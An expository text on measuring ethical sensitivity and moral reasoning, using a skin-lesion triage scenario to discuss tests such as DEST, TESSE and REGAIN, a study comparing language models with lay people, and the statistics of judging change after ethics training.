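> You test software at a company that makes a smartphone tool community clinics use to sort photographs of skin lesions into low-risk and high-risk. Twelve clinics start using a new version on Monday. It takes 1.8 seconds per photograph, down from 3.1, and works offline. In your tests it caught 91 of every 100 dangerous lesions, up from 88. It caught 92 on newer phones and 89 on older ones, 92 in daylight and 90 indoors, 93 on lighter skin and 79 on darker skin. Two clinics have asked for larger buttons. The product manager wants your comments by noon. What would you raise, and why?

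A careful tester may spot the 79 because it is the lowest number, so the scoring has to distinguish finding a defect from seeing an ethical problem. Someone who writes "accuracy drops on darker skin, retrain later" has found a defect, but it isn't clear that they have seen an ethical problem, as it would be if they had written that patients with darker skin would be more likely to go home with an undetected cancer.

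The instructions can also give the problem away. In some tests, respondents are told that the purpose is to assess whether they notice ethical issues, and in others this is hidden. Jordan (2007), in *Taking the First Step Toward a Moral Action*, reviews both kinds and suggests that they measure different things. People who know the purpose only have to interpret a situation they already regard as ethical, while the others must first realise that it raises an ethical issue. Jordan thinks it reasonable to reveal the purpose when checking whether students have learned a professional code or understood a course. Hiding it may be better in fields without an explicit code, or where ethical issues arise only some of the time. AI development seems to be such a field.

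In one study in Jordan's review, 111 television viewers watched a story about a hit-and-run accident and were then interviewed, supposedly about their opinions of TV news. On average, they mentioned 3.6 of the 11 ethical issues in the coverage and fewer than two of the six groups of people affected.

Removing loaded words from a scenario may make little difference. In another study, 291 people who gather information about business rivals read scenarios with or without words such as "integrity" and "misrepresentation". The words made no significant difference to how many respondents raised ethical or legal issues, although Jordan suspects they were too weak a cue. More serious consequences did make respondents more likely to raise such issues, so a scenario in which someone might die will probably alert readers to an ethical problem even if the wording is neutral.

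It is also hard to keep the purpose hidden in a repeated test. If researchers explain the real purpose after the first session, respondents will look for ethical problems in the second. If their ethics committee agrees, the researchers can describe the study as one about product decisions and wait until the last session to explain the rest. Even then, students will guess the purpose if an ethics lecturer hands out the test in class.

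### The dental test

This kind of testing began with the Dental Ethical Sensitivity Test (DEST), which Muriel Bebeau, James Rest and a colleague described in 1985. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Integrity in Scientific Research* (2002) explains how such tests work. Students watch or listen to a recorded conversation that contains clues to an ethical problem. They then take over the professional's role and reply aloud, as if to the patient. Afterward, they explain why they replied as they did, how they expect the patient to react, and what someone should do in similar situations. Trained raters judge how well each student interpreted the issues. In the DEST, these include whether the patient understands her condition, whether she can make the decision, and what she can afford.

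Having to reply makes this more like real work than choosing from a list. The reply also shows what a student was paying attention to, for example if she talks only about crowns and root canals. The results were fairly reliable. Jordan reports a correlation of 0.87 between raters and an average correlation of 0.69 between two sessions about two weeks apart. Third-year students scored higher than first-year students.

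DEST scores correlated only moderately with scores on the Defining Issues Test, at 0.51 for first-year students and 0.24 (not significant) for third-year students. This is some of the best evidence that noticing an ethical problem and judging it are different abilities, and that teaching one may not improve the other. But unreliable tests can make a correlation look weaker than it is, and the DEST's internal consistency was only 0.61 for first-year students and 0.78 for third-year students.

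The DEST does not test whether people notice a problem unprompted, because respondents know it is about professional ethics. It is also expensive, since someone has to transcribe the answers and trained raters have to score them. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council point out that such tests have mostly been used in research.

The Test for Ethical Sensitivity in Science (TESS) is a cheaper written test for science students, who take it without knowing its purpose. Students read about a proposal to genetically modify animals for medical research and list three questions that people should discuss before deciding on it. Raters then separate the ethical questions from those that scientific, financial or technical data alone could answer. Students who took an ethics course improved more than a comparison group, but many students in the comparison group also improved, and many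 got worse. The test's developer acknowledged that scores depend on more than ethical sensitivity. Students list only three questions, so a score can change if a different question happens to come to mind first.

All these tests need a list of the issues people should notice. Some test developers take it from a professional code, but Jordan describes a case that suggests a code can leave out moral issues. A recall coordinator at Ford voted against recalling the Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another vehicle hit it from behind. He later wrote that his decision had been acceptable by professional and legal standards, but questioned whether it had been moral. A test based only on the code would have listed no issue for him to miss. AI developers have less settled codes than dentists, so the list for their test would need to come from several kinds of people, including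 some whom the products affect.

### The engineering and science version

In *The Test of Ethical Sensitivity in Science and Engineering (TESSE)*, Borenstein, Drake and colleagues (2008) tried to make a test that large classes could take. The test has seven one-paragraph cases. In one, Elena's group has built theoretical models of a public works system, and Matt's group has built a simulation. The day before the deadline, the two groups find that their predictions differ significantly. Matt suggests using the simulation results because they match what he expected.

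Respondents first describe in their own words any ethical issues they see in the case. On the next page, they see the case again with eight statements and rate whether each one corresponds to an ethical issue in it. One statement says that Matt is being dishonest in not investigating the discrepancy. Respondents judge only whether this raises an issue present in the case, not whether it is true. As in the DIT-2, some statements sound impressive but mean nothing, such as "Jan has underestimated the potential for leveraging intellectual capital."

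The best idea in TESSE is that three of the seven cases contain no ethical problem. Strongly agreeing with a genuine issue earns 2 points, and strongly agreeing with anything else loses 2, so people can't score well by treating everything as an ethical issue.

A neutral version of the scenario matters a great deal when a class takes a test twice. Suppose that, before a course, 40 of 100 students object to the unequal error rates in the skin-lesion release note, and 10 raise a fairness objection to a neutral version where the tool works equally well on everyone. After the course, 70 object to the original and 40 to the neutral version. The rise from 40 to 70 would look like a large improvement on its own, but the gap between the two versions is still 30 points, so the students may have become more suspicious without becoming better at telling the cases apart.

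In the pilot, 267 students in ethics-related courses and 131 students in other courses took TESSE at the start and end of a semester. Average scores barely changed, falling by 0.02 points in the ethics group and 0.06 in the other group on a scale from −2 to 2. The difference between these changes was not significant (*p* = 0.26). The ethics group did better on one of the neutral cases, about choosing materials (*p* = 0.04), but if the seven cases are independent, there is about a 30 percent chance that at least one would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by luck.

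Students who had taken a full ethics course before the pilot had higher starting scores, 0.83 compared with 0.75. Borenstein and colleagues count this as evidence that the test is valid, but it could also mean that students who care about ethics are more likely to take ethics courses. In another neutral case, an engineer responds to an instruction from management without creating an ethical problem. The researchers called the results for this case "frankly baffling". Perhaps some students assumed that any instruction from management in an ethics test must involve an ethical problem, and the open question had already told them to look for ethical issues.

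Borenstein and colleagues hoped to drop the open question later, because ratings are easier to score. That would remove the part that comes closest to testing whether respondents notice issues themselves, since the statements they rate already name the issues.

### A course in technology ethics

In *Psychological Measurement of Technology Ethics Education using the REGAIN Empirical Framework*, Foster-Hanson, Oktar and colleagues (2025) tried a different way of avoiding cues. They compared 67 undergraduates who had taken a technology ethics course with 315 others at the same research university in the northeastern United States. The course covered ethical theories and cases of harm, and students played developers making decisions with little information.

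REGAIN stands for the six things the survey measures: reasoning, evaluation of one's own reasoning, goals, awareness, information-seeking and norms. Each student imagined developing four of eight products, such as facial recognition software. Each product had two matching descriptions, one that stated possible ethical concerns and one that didn't. Students first read two descriptions that didn't state the concerns, then two that did.

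The order of the questions was also deliberate. After each description, students wrote which factors developers should consider and answered questions about how they would decide. They rated three statements about ethics, such as "There are very important ethical aspects to this situation", only after the second and fourth descriptions. By then, they had given their free answers about both unlabelled products.

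| Average rating | Ethics students | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of ethical issues (1–7) | 5.77 | 5.20 |
| Would rely on deliberation | 5.82 | 5.43 |
| Would rely on intuition | 3.54 | 4.05 |
| Long-term consequences are predictable | 3.49 | 4.10 |
| Would consider the organisation's goals | 4.74 | 5.13 |
| Would consider society's goals | 5.72 | 5.36 |
| Would seek more information | 6.13 | 5.72 |
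| Would seek diverse perspectives | 5.92 | 5.51 |

All these differences were statistically significant. The ethics students were no more confident in their decisions, which is reassuring if the course could have made them overconfident. Compared with the other students, they were also more pessimistic about the industry, since they thought developers normally give more weight to their own careers. But most of the ratings are self-reports, and students who have just finished an ethics course know they are supposed to deliberate and think about society.

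The researchers had predicted that the difference between the two groups would depend on whether the description was labelled, but they found no significant interaction (*p* = 0.47). They also found no clear difference between the groups on the unlabelled descriptions alone, and suggest that the ethics group may have been too small to reveal one. The study leaves open whether the course improved noticing, because without an interaction there is also no good evidence that the groups differed less on the unlabelled descriptions than on the labelled ones.

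The free answers about the two unlabelled products are a better measure of noticing, because students wrote them before the survey mentioned ethics. The ethics students were more likely to use terms about ethics, fairness, bias and similar ideas, whether or not the description was labelled. Some of this difference could reflect vocabulary rather than noticing. A student who wrote that the police might arrest the wrong person had arguably noticed more than one who wrote "consider the ethics", but may not have used any of the listed terms.

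Labelling had only a small effect. Across both groups, awareness averaged 5.62 for labelled descriptions and 5.35 for unlabelled ones. Part of this gap could come from the order, since the labelled descriptions always came second, after students had answered the first set of ethics questions. Even without a label, the product's name may be enough to alert students, since most have probably heard that facial recognition is controversial.

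Responses to the three awareness statements were also not very consistent with one another. Their Cronbach's alpha was 0.55, below the researchers' minimum of 0.70 for combining them into one score, so the researchers analysed the ratings separately within one statistical model. One statement was worded negatively ("This matter clearly does not involve ethics or moral issues"), and people who read quickly can easily answer such a statement the wrong way round. Thirty-nine students failed an attention check at the start of the survey. The researchers had planned to exclude such students but kept them because there were so many.

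The study also cannot show that the course caused the differences. Students were not randomly assigned to it, and only about half of the 132 enrolled students took part. Foster-Hanson and colleagues had planned to compare answers from before and after the course, but dropped this because only 33 ethics students completed both surveys. The early surveys showed no significant differences between the groups, except that the ethics students were less open-minded. This is weak evidence against the possibility that the ethics students were already more thoughtful before the course, but 33 students are too few to rule that out.

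### Is noticing a separate skill?

The researchers at KInIT use a broader definition. Their "broad moral sensitivity" for people who build AI has seven components.

| Component | In the skin-lesion case |
|---|---|
| Awareness | Seeing that the gap between 93 and 79 is an ethical matter |
| Ascribing importance | Treating it as a possible reason to delay, not a bug for the next update |
| Framing | Describing it as an unequal risk of missed cancer, not a missed accuracy target |
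| Role-taking | Considering the decision as a patient with darker skin, or as one in the four-month queue |
| Resolving trade-offs | Weighing faster triage against unequal errors |
| Foresight | Expecting that busy staff may stop checking the low-risk results |
| Judgment | Deciding what the team should do |

Rest would have put the weighing and the final judgment in his second component, moral judgment. If a test combines all seven into one "sensitivity" score, a student who gets better at arguing about trade-offs will seem to have gotten better at noticing problems. The broad definition describes good professional practice well, but anyone using it to track people over time should report awareness separately. KInIT finds that the EERI covers every component except foresight. That finding probably overstates how well the EERI tests awareness, since its scenarios and items state the issues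 for respondents.

KInIT's researchers also ask whether this broad sensitivity is just a new name for practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation requires and act well in it. They compare it with three models of practical wisdom. In the first, which follows Aristotle, practical wisdom belongs to a person's whole character and depends on an idea of the good life. The second treats it as a single kind of ethical expertise. The third, from psychology, combines moral aims with the ability to consider several perspectives and recognise the limits of one's knowledge. The researchers find the third model closest, but conclude that broad sensitivity is a separate, narrower competence. It is specific to AI work, people can learn its parts, and it doesn't guarantee that they will act well.

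This is a reasonable way to define a term, but it doesn't show whether the skills are separate in real people. To find out, researchers would have to test the same developers on both and see whether those who do well on one also do well on the other. In one of the tests KInIT reviewed, a questionnaire on practical wisdom, recognising morally relevant situations and recognising morally irrelevant ones formed two distinct components. That supports TESSE's use of neutral cases, since someone may be good at the first and bad at the second.

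Whether people notice an ethical problem also depends on the information in front of them. In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) studies the ethical sensitivity of machine learning engineers as they prepare training data, defining it as their propensity to notice, analyse and act on the socially important aspects of their work. In a later paper, which KInIT draws on, Boyd reports that datasheets help these engineers notice and understand ethical issues in the data. A datasheet is a document that accompanies a dataset and describes its origin, contents and suitable uses. An engineer on the skin-lesion team might never count how many training photographs show darker skin, but she would probably notice if the datasheet listed the proportion as one in seven.

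If a company introduces datasheets between two tests, its engineers may notice more problems in the second test even though they themselves haven't changed. That would be good for patients, but a researcher who wants to measure changes in the engineers has to give them the same documents each time.

Boyd has also applied the idea of ethical sensitivity to technology design teams, where individual scores can be misleading. If each of five team members independently has a 30 percent chance of noticing the problem, the probability that at least one of them notices is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent. The probability will be lower if they share the same training and overlook the same things, and someone who notices the problem still has to tell the others.

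### Language models, lay people and philosophers

*Discerning What Matters* (2026) is the clearest attempt to compare ready-made scenarios with messier ones. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues presented it at the second conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). Its respondents included the language models Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 Chat, Gemini 1.5 Flash, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results are poor evidence about current models, but they are still useful for test design.

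In the first experiment, the models and 22 lay people responded to 12 published vignettes, including the Heinz dilemma. They listed up to five morally relevant features, divided 100 points among them by importance, gave reasons, recommended an action and said what else they would want to know. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers and picked the better one on each task.

The second experiment used 12 new scenarios with fewer loaded words and more irrelevant detail. In one, Marcus, an unemployed software engineer with a sick partner, gets an offer to develop facial recognition. Readers learn about the polished concrete floors and the smell of coffee, and that governments could use the technology to track dissidents. This time the researchers added answers from nine professional philosophers and recruited 586 new people to judge.

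Kilov and colleagues estimated a coefficient, *β*, for each model, with the lay answers set at zero. It converts into the chance that a judge prefers the model's answer to the lay person's:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta}}$$

For identifying morally relevant features, the chances were as follows. "No clear difference" means that the coefficient was not statistically significant.

| Model | Published vignettes | New scenarios |
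|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 Chat | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Four models beat the lay answers on the published vignettes, but on the new scenarios none did and three did worse. In the second experiment, two models were also worse at weighing the features, but none differed clearly from lay people in the later steps of giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. A test that listed the relevant features at the start would have missed the models' weakness in identifying them.

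The irrelevant detail may not be the whole explanation. The models could have seen the published vignettes in training, and the second experiment also had different stories, respondents and judges. The researchers picked the best of several human answers to each scenario but used each model's first answer, so the human standard was higher than that of an average person. GPT-4o helped rewrite the new scenarios, which might have made them easier for that model. The task explicitly asked both people and models to find morally relevant features, so even this experiment didn't test whether they would consider morality unprompted.

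The philosophers did no better than the lay people on any of the five tasks, although the researchers had expected them to. However, only nine philosophers took part, and the judges were members of the public, who may not have valued what philosophers do well.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) connects this research to what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, in which a model imitates moral reasoning without having stable commitments. Students can similarly imitate moral reasoning by repeating phrases from a course. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Haas and colleagues also argue that moral competence involves dealing with many considerations at once, including irrelevant ones. A scenario has to include some irrelevant details to test this.

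But the distracting details have to fit the story. One of the new scenarios mentions that a dying woman has blue hair, and a reader may spend time wondering why. For engineers, loading times and requests for larger buttons are better distractions, because real release notes often mention them.

A cleaner experiment would use two versions of one case, such as the original skin-lesion scenario and the release note, and give each to a random half of the class. Both halves would answer the same neutral question about what they would raise before Monday. Suppose that before a course, 80 percent of students given the original scenario mention the risk to patients with darker skin, compared with 30 percent of those given the release note. After the course, with two versions of a comparable case, the figures are 95 and 32 percent. The students would have become better at discussing a problem pointed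 out to them, but hardly any better at finding one themselves.

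## How to tell a real change from error

Suppose 12 engineers who build medical AI take a ranking test like the EERI in January, attend an ethics workshop in March and take the test again in December. Their average P score rises from 52 to 60. The workshop could have caused the rise, but so could chance, other events that year, or a change in how the engineers approached the test. The researcher can calculate how large a change chance could produce, but ruling out the other explanations depends mostly on the study's design.

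### Four designs

The manager tested one group before and after, which is the weakest design. The same 12 people took both tests, so differences between people can't explain the rise, but almost anything that happened between January and December could have caused it.

Researchers who use this design sometimes argue that nothing else could have changed the answers so quickly. *Outcome of a research ethics training workshop among clinicians and scientists* reports on a workshop at a Nigerian university. The researchers had no comparison group, as they acknowledge, but they find it hard to see what else could explain the changes. That is reasonable for facts about research rules, which few people pick up by accident in a few weeks. It is less convincing for the engineers, who had nine months of work, news and conversation between the workshop and the second test. A shorter interval makes the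 argument stronger, but the researchers in Nigeria say their follow-up was too short to show whether people remembered what they had learned.

A comparison group takes the same tests on the same dates but doesn't attend the workshop. If the workshop team's average rises by 8 points and the comparison team's rises by 5, then practice, news and another year's experience may explain 5 of the 8 points. The teams may also have differed from the start. Perhaps the manager sent the first team to the workshop because its product had just failed an audit, and the audit alone would have made its members more careful.

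Random assignment deals with this problem because only chance decides who attends, but it still matters what the researcher compares. *Building research capacity in Botswana* (Barchi, Kasimatis-Singleton and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial of research ethics training in which all participants attended two seminars and were randomly assigned to one of two online programmes. A difference between the groups would show how the two online programmes compared, but not whether the seminars worked, because everyone attended them.

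Companies may not want to deny training to half their staff, but they can delay it for that half, randomly choosing who attends in March and who attends the following January. The second group serves as a comparison until it attends, and its scores should then rise too if the training works. If colleagues are likely to pass on what they learned, the researcher can assign whole teams instead of individuals. Each group needs several teams, because with only two teams in total, a new manager in one could produce the entire difference.

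Testing people repeatedly over years shows whether a gain lasts. Two or more tests before the workshop also show whether scores were already rising. On its own, this design doesn't rule out outside events as the cause of a change, and it gives people more practice with the test and more time to drop out. It works best when combined with randomly assigned or delayed training.

| Design | What it removes | What it leaves |
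|---|---|---|
| One group, before and after | Differences between people, if everyone takes both tests | Almost everything that changed in between |
| Comparison group | Practice, general news, ordinary experience | Differences between the groups |
| Random or delayed training | Systematic differences between the groups at the start | Unequal dropout, answering to please |
| Repeated tests over years | Trends that began before the training, gains that soon fade | Outside events, more practice, more dropout |

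### Practice effects and parallel scenarios

A practice effect is a change in score caused by having taken the test before. For example, an engineer who puzzled over the skin-lesion figures in January may have discussed them with colleagues. In December she asks at once how many lesions the clinics catch without the tool, because she remembers that this fact was missing.

The best measurements of practice effects come from cognitive ability tests. Sommer and Arendasy (2025), in *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, report average gains of 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations when people retake the identical test, and 0.22 to 0.23 when they take a different version. The gains shrink with time but remain noticeable after several years. If practice effects on the EERI were as large, retaking the identical test could add about 7 points, nearly all of the team's 8. Ethics tests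 may produce smaller gains because people can't work out a correct answer as they can with a number puzzle. But people taking ability tests learn which strategies work even with little or no feedback, so practice may still affect scores on ethics tests.

One way to reduce the practice effect is to let everyone practise before the first real test. *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects* reviews research in which cognitive scores rose up to the third sitting and then levelled off. But two practice rounds would be tedious for busy engineers and would use up good scenarios. An untrained comparison group is usually more practical, because its gain estimates the practice effect.

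Parallel scenarios also help, but it is hard to decide how different they should be. Sommer and Arendasy found that when only surface details change, people often gain almost as much from practice as they do when they retake an identical test. An engineer who remembers the skin-lesion tool would probably know where to look in the wristband version, which has nearly the same figures.

Larger changes cause a different problem by making scores less consistent between versions. Lievens and Sackett (2007), in *Situational judgment tests in high-stakes settings*, studied alternate versions of tests that describe a problem and ask how the respondent would handle it. Among 3,361 people, even small changes to the context made scores on the two versions significantly less consistent. Stricter rules for writing the second version improved consistency.

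*Professional Decision-Making in Research (PDR)* (DuBois, Chibnall and colleagues, 2015) describes a test for scientists written to such rules. It has two forms, each with 16 problems. For each problem, respondents choose the two of six options they would be most likely to take, and get a point only if both reflect good strategies, such as seeking help. Both forms have the same number of options for a given strategy, such as 13 for seeking help and 12 for testing one's assumptions. When 300 researchers funded by the US National Institutes of Health took both forms, they averaged 13.04 and 13.33 out of 16, and the scores correlated at 0.70.

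The forms therefore seem about equally difficult, but they don't rank people in quite the same order. Everyone completed both in one survey, so the correlation might be lower if people took them a year apart. Antes, Dineen and colleagues (2020) made a similar test for doctors, described in *Professional decision-making in medicine*. Its two forms correlated at 0.61 among 63 medical students, and the researchers want more data before treating the forms as parallel.

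Rotation cancels out any remaining difference in difficulty. Half of the team takes form A first and form B second, and the other half does the reverse. Suppose B is 6 points easier than A, and everyone's reasoning improves by 4 points. Scores then rise by 10 points in the half that starts with A and fall by 2 points in the half that starts with B, so the average change across the two halves is 4 points, which matches the real improvement.

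| | January | December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half who take A first | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| Half who take B first | 56 | 54 | −2 |
| Average | 53 | 57 | +4 |

If everyone had taken A first, the average gain would have been 10, more than twice the real improvement.

### Regression to the mean

Companies often send the people with the worst scores for training. Those people will probably score closer to the average next time even if the training is useless, because a very low score usually reflects some bad luck as well as weak reasoning. An engineer may have slept badly or misread a question, and her luck probably won't be as bad again.

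Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, give a standard formula for estimating a person's true score from the observed score *X*, the group's mean *M* and the test's reliability *r*:

$$T = rX + (1-r)M$$

If the reliability is 0.7 and the mean is 60, an engineer who scored 35 has an estimated true score of 0.7 × 35 + 0.3 × 60 = 42.5. We would therefore expect her to score 7.5 points higher on a retest even if she learned nothing, and someone who scored 85 to score 7.5 points lower. A manager who saw both changes might conclude that the workshop had helped weak reasoners and harmed strong ones.

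A researcher can avoid this mistake by choosing the low scorers first and then randomly deciding which of them to train. In *The effect and comparison of training in ethical decision-making*, researchers selected 66 nurses with below-average moral reasoning scores and randomly assigned them to group discussions, lectures or no training. All three groups should regress by about the same amount, so regression can't explain a difference between them.

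The odds that a nurse's score for principled thinking would rise were about 13 times as high after discussions as after lectures, with a 95 percent interval of 3.2 to 16.0. An odds ratio with that interval would normally be about 7, so the figures may contain an error, and the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

If random assignment isn't possible, the researcher can test people once to select them and again before training. The second score is a fairer starting point because it wasn't used to select them.

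### Dropout and low effort

A team's average score can rise because its membership has changed. If four engineers who average 35 leave a team of 12 that averages 50, the remaining eight will average 57.5. The team will seem to have gained 7.5 points, although nobody's score has changed.

Comparing only people who took both tests removes this error, but the result can still be wrong if the people who left would have changed differently from those who stayed. For example, two engineers might have become cynical and quit after losing an argument about a release. Their scores might have fallen, but the paired results leave them out. Researchers can report the leavers' first scores, ask people to take a final test before they go, and calculate how far the leavers' scores would have had to fall to cancel the team's gain. In this team, if the eight who stayed gained 6 points each, the four leavers'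 scores would have had to fall by 12 points each to bring the average change to zero.

Low effort can also move a team's average. If two of the 12 engineers hurry through the December test before a deadline and each score 30 instead of 60, the average drops by 5 points. Someone short of time might instead have a chatbot write the answers, which could raise the score. The remedy is to give people the same paid time and supervision at every test and to decide in advance which answers to exclude. For *The Challenges of Assessing In-the-Moment Ethical Decision-Making*, researchers timed an expert taking the EERI to see how long it reasonably required, then excluded anyone who finished in under 1,000 seconds. Fast readers may also fall below such a limit, so it helps to report the results with and without the excluded answers.

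### Answering to please

If the company's head of responsible AI runs the workshop, stresses fairness throughout and then collects the tests, the engineers will know what she hopes to read. *The Retrospective Pretest*, Global Family Research Project's guide to evaluating training, raises the concern that participants may say they learned something in order to make their trainers look good.

An untrained comparison group doesn't solve this problem, because its members haven't heard what the trainer wants. It would be better for an outside researcher to collect the answers under code numbers and promise that managers will see only averages. The researcher can also include a scenario where following the trainer's most repeated advice would be a mistake. For example, if the trainer kept saying "when in doubt, delay", the scenario could describe a delay that clearly harms more people than a release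 would. An engineer who still recommends delay may be repeating the lesson.

DuBois and colleagues found no correlation (−0.02) between scores on their test and a general tendency to give flattering answers about oneself. They conclude that people would find it difficult to "fake high", but the evidence doesn't quite support this. The researchers who took the test were paid volunteers with no trainer to impress, and a general habit of self-flattery is different from knowing what a particular trainer wants to hear. A better check would be to ask half of a group to answer honestly and the other half to score as high as they can.

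### Outside events and changes in a test's meaning

If a rival's diagnostic tool harms patients in August and the story is widely reported, engineers may write more about patient safety in December whether or not they attended a workshop. A comparison team tested on the same dates helps rule out this explanation, because it will have seen the same news. A comparison team won't help with an event that affects only one team, such as a failure in that team's own product. Staggering the workshops across several teams makes such events easier to detect, because a real effect should appear after each team's workshop. A diary of major incidents, new laws and changes of manager also helps.

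The same wording can also change meaning as working methods change. If a scenario asks whether an engineer should let an AI agent change a product's code without a person reading every line, respondents may read it as a question about recklessness one year and as a question about how good the automatic checks are two years later.

Rest and colleagues faced a slower version of this problem. They kept the original Defining Issues Test unchanged for over 25 years so that studies would remain comparable, although its Vietnam War dilemma was long out of date. When they wrote a new version, they gave both tests to the same people and varied the order for most of them. This is a good way to update a scenario about AI. If the same people average 55 on the old version and 60 on the new one in the same month, the researcher knows not to count a 5-point rise from the old version to the new one as progress.

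Such an overlap shows how scores on the two versions compare, but not how people interpret the old scenario. To learn this, the researcher can ask a few respondents each year to explain what the main conflict is and what the people in the story would normally do. If the explanations have changed, it is safer to report the scenario separately than to include it in a total.

### Response shift and then-tests

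People can also change the standard by which they judge themselves. For example, an engineer might rate her ability to spot ethical problems in data at 6 out of 7 before a workshop, then learn about several kinds of problem she had never considered. Afterwards she is better at spotting them but rates herself only 5, because she now knows how much there is to miss.

Researchers call this response shift. *Back to the future* (2020), a paper on how to measure it, warns that self-ratings can fall even when understanding has improved. According to Nakonezny and Rodgers, people are using different scale units at the two tests.

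The usual remedy is a then-test, also called a retrospective pretest. After the workshop, the engineer rates both her current ability and her ability before the workshop, using her present standard for both. If she gives herself a 5 for her current ability and a 3 for her earlier ability, she believes she has improved by 2 points, although her original ratings fell from 6 before the workshop to 5 after it. The difference between her original 6 and her retrospective 3 is an estimate of the response shift.

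This estimate depends on her memory, and people who have attended a workshop may assume they were worse before it. *Retrospective Pretest and Counterfactual Self-Report* describes a study in which one randomly chosen group of students rated themselves as they had been before an intervention, and the other as they would be if they had never had it. The two groups' answers were virtually identical, and the researchers doubt that people can tell these states apart. The states might really be much the same after a short course, but they should differ after a year in which engineers also learn from their work.

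Nimon, Zigarmi and Allen (2011) add that putting the "now" and "then" questions side by side may bias both, and that an earlier self-rating may affect later ones. Putting the questions on separate pages may reduce the first problem. To check for the second, the researcher can skip the January self-rating for a random half of the team.

A then-test makes sense only for self-ratings, because nobody can reliably answer the skin-lesion scenario as they would have a year ago. If an engineer's self-rating falls while independent raters give her written answers higher scores, response shift is a likely explanation. If her written answers also get worse, the lower self-rating may be accurate.

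### What can be said of a team

Even if a study avoids all these problems, chance still affects the average. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. For an average change, it is the standard deviation of the individual changes divided by the square root of the number of people:

$$SE = \frac{SD_{\text{change}}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

In the study of EERI scores above, the standard deviation of the changes in P was 18.71 points. For its 178 students, the standard error of the mean change is 18.71/√178 = 1.40 points. For 12 engineers, it would be 18.71/√12 = 5.40 points if the changes in their scores varied as much as the students' did.

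A 95 percent margin is about twice the standard error for a large group. For a team that has to estimate the spread from its own 12 results, the margin is 2.20 times the standard error, or about 12 points.

| People tested twice | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.37 | ±23 |
| 12 | 5.40 | ±12 |
| 30 | 3.42 | ±7 |
| 100 | 1.87 | ±4 |
| 178 | 1.40 | ±3 |

The medical AI team's 8-point rise is therefore consistent with a true change anywhere from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 20. The manager can report that the average rose by 8 points, but that the result is too uncertain to show either that reasoning improved or that the workshop had no effect. With 24 people, the margin would be just under 8 points, and the same rise would be just large enough to distinguish from chance.

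Adding a comparison team of 12 widens the margin to about 16 points, because chance affects both teams' averages. If the trained team gained 8 points and the comparison team gained 5, the estimated effect of the workshop is 3 points, give or take 16. This is a better estimate than the original 8 because it allows for practice and news, which could have raised both teams' scores. But it is so uncertain that a small company would do better to pool results from several teams or workshops.

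The 12-point margin applies if the manager wants to know what would happen with similar engineers. If she cares only about these 12 people, only measurement error matters, and with a reliability of 0.7 the margin would be about 8 points. The team's rise would then be about as large as chance could plausibly produce.

Neither margin accounts for bias. If practice adds 5 points to everyone's score, testing a thousand engineers will give a very precise estimate of the change, but it will be 5 points too high.

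### What can be said of one engineer

For one person, errors have no chance to cancel out. Jacobson and Truax developed a way to decide whether a psychotherapy patient's score had changed by more than error would explain. Their reliable change index divides the change by the spread of differences that error alone would produce:

$$RC = \frac{X_2 - X_1}{S_{\text{diff}}}, \qquad S_{\text{diff}} = SD\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

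*SD* is the standard deviation of scores on the first test, and *r* is the test's reliability. If nothing has really changed, an index above 1.96 or below -1.96 should occur only about 5 percent of the time. In the worked example, a patient moves from 32.5 to 47.5 on a test with a standard deviation of 7.5 and a reliability of 0.8. The 15-point change is 3.16 times *S*<sub>diff</sub>, so it counts as reliable.

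The same 15 points would be much weaker evidence of a real change on the EERI. The students' first P scores had a standard deviation of 17.59. If we assume a reliability of 0.7, *S*<sub>diff</sub> is 17.59 × √0.6 = 13.6, and a reliable change has to be at least 1.96 × 13.6, or about 27 points. An engineer who went from 50 to 65 would be well short of that.

The threshold depends on the assumed reliability of 0.7. With a reliability of 0.9, a change of 15 or 16 points would be enough. We can't tell from the published EERI figures which value is right, because they cover only consistency within single scenarios. *Reliable change and the reliable change index* (Blampied, 2022) describes a dispute over which kind of reliability to use. Many researchers use Cronbach's alpha because it needs only one sitting, but a recent critic would accept only the correlation between two tests taken a short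 time apart. Finding that correlation for the EERI would require testing a group of engineers twice within a few weeks, without any training in between.

A change of less than 27 points doesn't show that an engineer's reasoning has stayed the same. Blampied calls such results indeterminate. An engineer whose reasoning really improved by 10 points would have only about a one-in-nine chance of showing a reliable improvement. If a company tested 100 engineers whose reasoning hadn't changed, about five of their scores would still change by 27 points or more by chance, in either direction.

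Practice with the test can also raise scores. If untrained colleagues gained 5 points on average, a simple correction subtracts 5 from each trained engineer's gain. Someone who rose by 30 points would then have a corrected gain of 25, which is below the 27 points required for a reliable change. Averaging scores from two parallel forms at each date would lower that requirement to about 19 points if the errors on the two forms are unrelated.

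Some tests leave too little room for improvement. The first form of DuBois and colleagues' test has a standard deviation of 2.31 and a reliability of 0.70, so a reliable change is about 3.5 points. A researcher who began with the average score of 13 would need 16.5 to show a reliable improvement, but the maximum is 16.

A manager can therefore say that an engineer's score rose by 20 points and that this is within the range of ordinary error. The rise doesn't show that the engineer now reasons better about ethics, and the manager can't use the score to decide on a promotion. Even a 30-point fall wouldn't show that the engineer is unfit for the job, though it would be a reason to read her answers and talk with her. Blampied warns against using the index alone to classify someone, for example as fit for work.

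### Reading several measures together

Researchers who record choices, reasons, noticing and confidence separately can often learn more from which of these changed than from a total score.

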